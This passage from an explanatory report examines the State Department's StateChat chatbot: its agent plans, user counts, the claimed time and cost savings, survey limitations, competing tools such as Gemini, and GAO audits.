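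Ritualo has described a more ambitious use, an agent that could coordinate much of a diplomat's move. The process runs through dozens of department systems and may include arranging schools for children and transport for pets. Fletcher would eventually like to make all administrative functions available through one chatbot, with other agents for particular areas of diplomatic work. She has also talked about putting agents on top of older systems to "buy us some time" before replacing them. That could spare employees from using some bad software, but the agents would still rely on the old data, including any errors.

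Progress on agents has been slower than the early statements suggested. MeriTalk reported that the department's data and AI strategy of September 30, 2025 included plans for agents. In early 2026 Fletcher said, "We're going to roll out agentic AI," though the department's 2025 list of AI uses didn't explicitly include any agents. In April 2026 Ritualo said the work was still "at an exploration stage." She wanted employees to understand that they are responsible for the outcomes, and the department to be able to monitor which decisions an agent makes and why.

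According to Smith, in July 2026 the playbook identified agent orchestration, the coordination of several agents on one task, as the department's next direction. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported $83 million in new awards at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation, partly for agentic AI. This money may help, but it's unclear how much will pay for agents at State. There is no public sign that StateChat can file a leave request yet.

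## How many people use StateChat, and does it save them time?

More than 62,000 people had used StateChat by June 2026, but probably far fewer use it in any given week. Users estimate that it saves them about two hours a week. That is plausible for frequent users, but no published study seems to have tested the estimate against a comparison group. The official totals for hours and dollars make sense only under assumptions that neither the department nor its funder has stated.

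### User numbers since launch

Officials have reported more users with each new figure since the department opened StateChat to all staff in 2024. The June 2025 figure is the least certain because CDO Magazine's *State Department Taps AI Chatbot to Help Form Foreign Service Selection Board* (2025) reported it second-hand.

| Date | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of first quarter after launch | 23,000 | Smith |
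| March 2025 | About 10,000 a week | FedScoop |
| June 2025 | About 40,000 | CDO Magazine |
| September 2025 | 45,000 to 50,000 | Government Executive |
| April 2026 | About 58,000 | FedScoop |
| June 2026 | More than 62,000 | MeriTalk |

Most of these totals seem to count everyone who has ever used the chatbot, though the wording varies. In September 2025 Government Executive described Fletcher's 45,000 to 50,000 as people who were using it at the time, while Global Government Forum wrote that this many had used it since launch. A running total doesn't fall when people try the tool once and never return. It may also include former employees such as Graviss, who led the center that built StateChat and left in February 2025.

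The March 2025 figure, about one in eight of the department's 80,000 staff, is the only one that measures regular use. Between 23,000 and 40,000 people had tried StateChat by then, so between a quarter and a little under half of them used it in an average week. If the same share held in June 2026, StateChat had roughly 15,000 to 27,000 weekly users. This is a rough guess, because training may have turned more people into regular users, or people who started later may have been less keen.

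Users had sent StateChat about 3 million prompts by March 2025, an average of at least 75 each. But a few thousand enthusiasts could have sent most of them, and many other users may have sent very few.

### What "98%" means

The Technology Modernization Fund describes StateChat as having reached 62,000 employees "at 98% adoption across global posts." The 98% is the share of posts where staff use StateChat, not the share of employees who use it. In April 2026, Ritualo said staff were using it in "over 98% of our 270 missions and posts," FedScoop reported, which means at least 265 posts. About 78% of employees, or 62,000 out of 80,000, had used it by June.

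A post may need only one user to count toward the 98%. Fletcher said that use at an embassy grows by "orders of magnitude" after a training session, which suggests that some posts started with very little use. Taken literally, the phrase means at least a tenfold increase. If one user is enough, such an embassy would have counted even before the training.

### The claimed hours and dollars

According to the Technology Modernization Fund, users save an average of two hours a week, and the top uses of StateChat together save 20,000 hours a week. The fund also projects savings of nearly 2 million hours in 2026, worth $94 million. It gives no working, and the obvious calculations produce very different totals:

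| Starting point | Hours in a year |
|---|---|
| 20,000 hours a week for 52 weeks | 1.04 million |
| 62,000 users saving two hours a week for 52 weeks | 6.4 million |
| The fund's projection for 2026 | Nearly 2 million |

The fund probably based its projection on regular users saving about two hours a week each. Two million hours a year is about 38,500 a week, which is what 19,000 people would save at that rate, and 19,000 is within the rough range for weekly users in 2026. Applying the two-hour average to everyone who has ever used StateChat would make the projection more than three times as high.

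The 20,000 hours are harder to reconcile with the other figures. They cover only the top uses, so other uses could make up the difference, but only if those saved almost as much time as the top ones. The fund may also have expected use to grow during 2026. Or the figure may be old. In March 2025 Silson told FedScoop that StateChat was saving 20,000 to 30,000 hours a week, and the lower figure is exactly two hours for each of the 10,000 weekly users at the time. If 20,000 is a new estimate for 2026, the hours saved had not grown even though the number of users had risen by more than half since June 2025.

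Silson's numbers also allow a check on the time saved per prompt. StateChat had been open to all staff for about 30 weeks, so 3 million prompts meant about 100,000 a week. Each prompt would have had to save 12 to 18 minutes on average to save 20,000 to 30,000 hours a week. Use was probably heavier by March than in the first weeks, which would lower this average somewhat. A prompt that translates a long article could easily save that much time, but the average looks high because it also includes follow-up questions, failed attempts and requests to shorten an email.

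The dollar value is less of a problem. $94 million for 2 million hours is $47 an hour, or about $98,000 for a full working year. By comparison, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention values 41,460 hours saved with its own chatbot at over $3.7 million, or about $89 an hour. At that rate, StateChat's projected savings would be worth $178 million. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) puts the full cost of an overseas Foreign Service position at more than $350 an hour. But the department also employs many local staff who cost far less, so $47 is a reasonable average if the hours are real.

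The department pays an officer the same salary whether a summary takes her ten minutes or two hours, so saving time doesn't leave it with an extra $94 million. The benefit depends on what she does with the time she saves. The fund says teams now spend more time on analysis and building relationships, but it offers no measurements.

Still, at $47 an hour, about 387,000 saved hours would cover the fund's $18.2 million, and that is a fifth of the hours projected for 2026 alone. The award could therefore pay off even if the claims are badly inflated. It's unclear whether StateChat as a whole pays off, because the department also has to pay for models, software and support staff, and there seems to be no public figure for those running costs.

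### The 2025 user survey

The department surveyed users from August 26 to September 26, 2025. About 3,700 employees began the survey and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyze, according to Smith. Among regular users, 90% reported saving time. The figure that 96% would recommend StateChat also comes from this survey. The fund repeats that figure without giving the number of respondents.

The 2,706 respondents were about 5% or 6% of the people who had used StateChat by then. Calculating a response rate would instead require knowing how many employees were invited. Participation was also voluntary, and people who like a tool are often more willing to answer questions about it.

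The department acknowledged the problem and said that statistical inference, which here would mean using the answers to estimate results for all users, was not appropriate. The fund's totals require an estimate of this kind. If all 2,706 respondents saved two hours a week, they would save about 5,400 hours in total, so most of the claimed 20,000 must come from people who didn't answer. If the fund's estimate relies on this survey, it goes against the department's own warning.

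The averages don't match well either. Respondents reported saving an average of 1.6 hours per week *per task*, while the fund's two hours are per user. Someone who saved the average amount on both translation and email would save 3.2 hours. The fund may have rounded 1.6 up and dropped "per task", or used a different calculation.

The survey is also old for a 2026 projection. StateChat changed models at least twice after the survey closed, so respondents may have rated a noticeably better or worse chatbot than the one employees used in 2026.

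### Why users' own estimates are weak evidence

An officer who reports saving two hours has to guess how long the same work would have taken without StateChat, and she may forget the 20 minutes she spent rewording a prompt or correcting a name. Some of the work would not have happened without StateChat. If it translates a local article that nobody would otherwise have translated, the embassy may be better informed, but it hasn't saved the hour a translator would have needed.

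The two-hour figure is similar to the result of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study cited in the Foreign Service Journal. AI users in that study reported saving 5.4% of their work time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. The similarity makes it less likely that the department picked an implausible number. But both figures rely on users' estimates, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

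A comparison group would show much more clearly whether StateChat saves time, and the department had a good chance to create one in 2024, when it admitted beta volunteers in waves. It could have compared volunteers who already had access with those still waiting. Both groups would have been keen on AI, so if the first group finished reports sooner or worked less overtime, StateChat would have been a likely reason. There's no public sign that the team tried this.

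The department could still do something similar with training. Fletcher's team already looks at how use changes at an embassy after a session. It could train randomly chosen embassies first, then time a standard task, such as the daily press summary, both there and at embassies still waiting for training. This would measure the effect of training and heavier use rather than of StateChat as a whole, but it would be far more convincing than asking people how much time they think they saved.

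The department's playbook instead recommends measuring impact through surveys and focus groups, Nextgov/FCW reported. Those methods are good for learning which tasks people find the tool useful for and why others are disappointed, but they measure hours saved poorly. Agencies that follow the advice will probably end up with the same kind of numbers.

Usage logs avoid some of these problems. StateChat had 10,000 weekly users in March 2025, and nobody seems to have required them to use it, so the figure is decent evidence that many people found it worth opening. The team also tracked "prompting success rates" during the beta, according to the State Department playbook. A current success rate and weekly user count would be more informative than another running total, but the department doesn't appear to have published either.

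### What gets in the way

Regular users who saved no time gave three reasons in the survey: the quality of the answers, the time they spent checking them, and poor integration with the systems they already used.

Silson told FedScoop in March 2025 that the department monitored StateChat continuously and found it "extraordinarily effective at responding" to questions, but he gave no error rate. Some regular users disagreed in the survey later that year. Better models can improve the answers, but the move to GPT-4.1 after the survey probably made answers about recent events worse because that model has an older training cutoff.

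The time spent checking is harder to reduce because the department requires a person to review everything the chatbot produces. Reviewing a 30-page translation may take up a small part of the time saved, but reviewing a three-sentence email can take as long as writing it. The department could make checking faster by having the chatbot link each claim to its source, as it already does when answering questions about the staff rulebook.

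There has been some progress on integration. Smith reported that the rulebook search, which used to have its own tab, now runs in the background of StateChat, so employees no longer need to know which tool to use. The mobile version that Silson described in March 2025 has taken longer. It was still in progress in early 2026, when FedScoop reported that officials "have worked toward" it.

Many employees are also still learning when to trust StateChat. "Familiarity does not necessarily mean confidence," Nextgov/FCW wrote in an October 2026 summary of a webcast with the chatbot's product owner, Erik Peterson. Two technology companies sponsored the summary, which has no data on how many employees lack confidence.

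### Gemini and other tools

Diplomats can also use AI tools other than StateChat at work. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes training designers who use Google's NotebookLM to let new officers ask questions about procedures. One officer combined three AI systems to analyze reactions to a speech, summarize cables and draft recommendations, and finished several days of work in an afternoon.

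Kruchoski, who worked at the department for 16 years, thinks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, is one of its best investments. Staff can use it through FAN.gov, the department's Google Workspace environment. He argues in The Foreign Service Journal that centralized tools "struggle with adoption because they can't anticipate every workflow." When headquarters is slow to offer something suitable, employees find commercial tools outside the department's systems, which is the security problem StateChat was supposed to solve.

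His case on cost is less clear. He gives a list price of $36 a month for a Google Workspace license with Gemini. For 62,000 people, that would be almost $27 million a year, more than the fund's entire award for StateChat and the platform around it. But a license also includes email, documents and other software, at least some of which the department already has, and large customers rarely pay full price. A fair comparison would also need to include StateChat's running costs.

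For an officer choosing between StateChat and Gemini on FAN.gov, security may matter more than price. StateChat is approved for sensitive documents and has access to cables. It's unclear whether Gemini on FAN.gov is allowed to handle the same material. If it isn't, it can't replace StateChat for much of a diplomat's work.

Kruchoski now works for Guidehouse, a consulting firm, where part of his job is helping organizations adopt new technology. His examples are success stories, and he concedes that this kind of informal spread is hard to track. He praises one tool built on StateChat, an assistant for writing Civil Service job descriptions that began in one office and that several others are now adapting. But he objects to headquarters deciding exactly what a tool does. The department seems to partly agree, since it advises other agencies in its playbook to let users build their own tools.

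There is no public count of employees who prefer Gemini, but the overlap makes StateChat's numbers harder to interpret. Someone who opens StateChat once a month and does everything else in Gemini still counts as a user. People who use several tools for one report may also struggle to say which one saved them time.

### Outside audits

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. These counts show how quickly agencies were adopting AI, but not whether any particular chatbot saves time.

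In January 2026, GAO (2026) counted 95 recommendations on cybersecurity and on buying and managing IT that the State Department's chief information officer had not yet fully carried out. One was to meet all federal requirements for event logging, which records activity on a system and helps investigators trace a breach. These are weaknesses in the department's IT generally, not findings about StateChat. Because 71 of the recommendations are sensitive, outsiders can't tell whether any of them concern the platform StateChat runs on.

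Neither review appears to have tested the claimed time savings. It's unclear whether the department's inspector general has examined StateChat.
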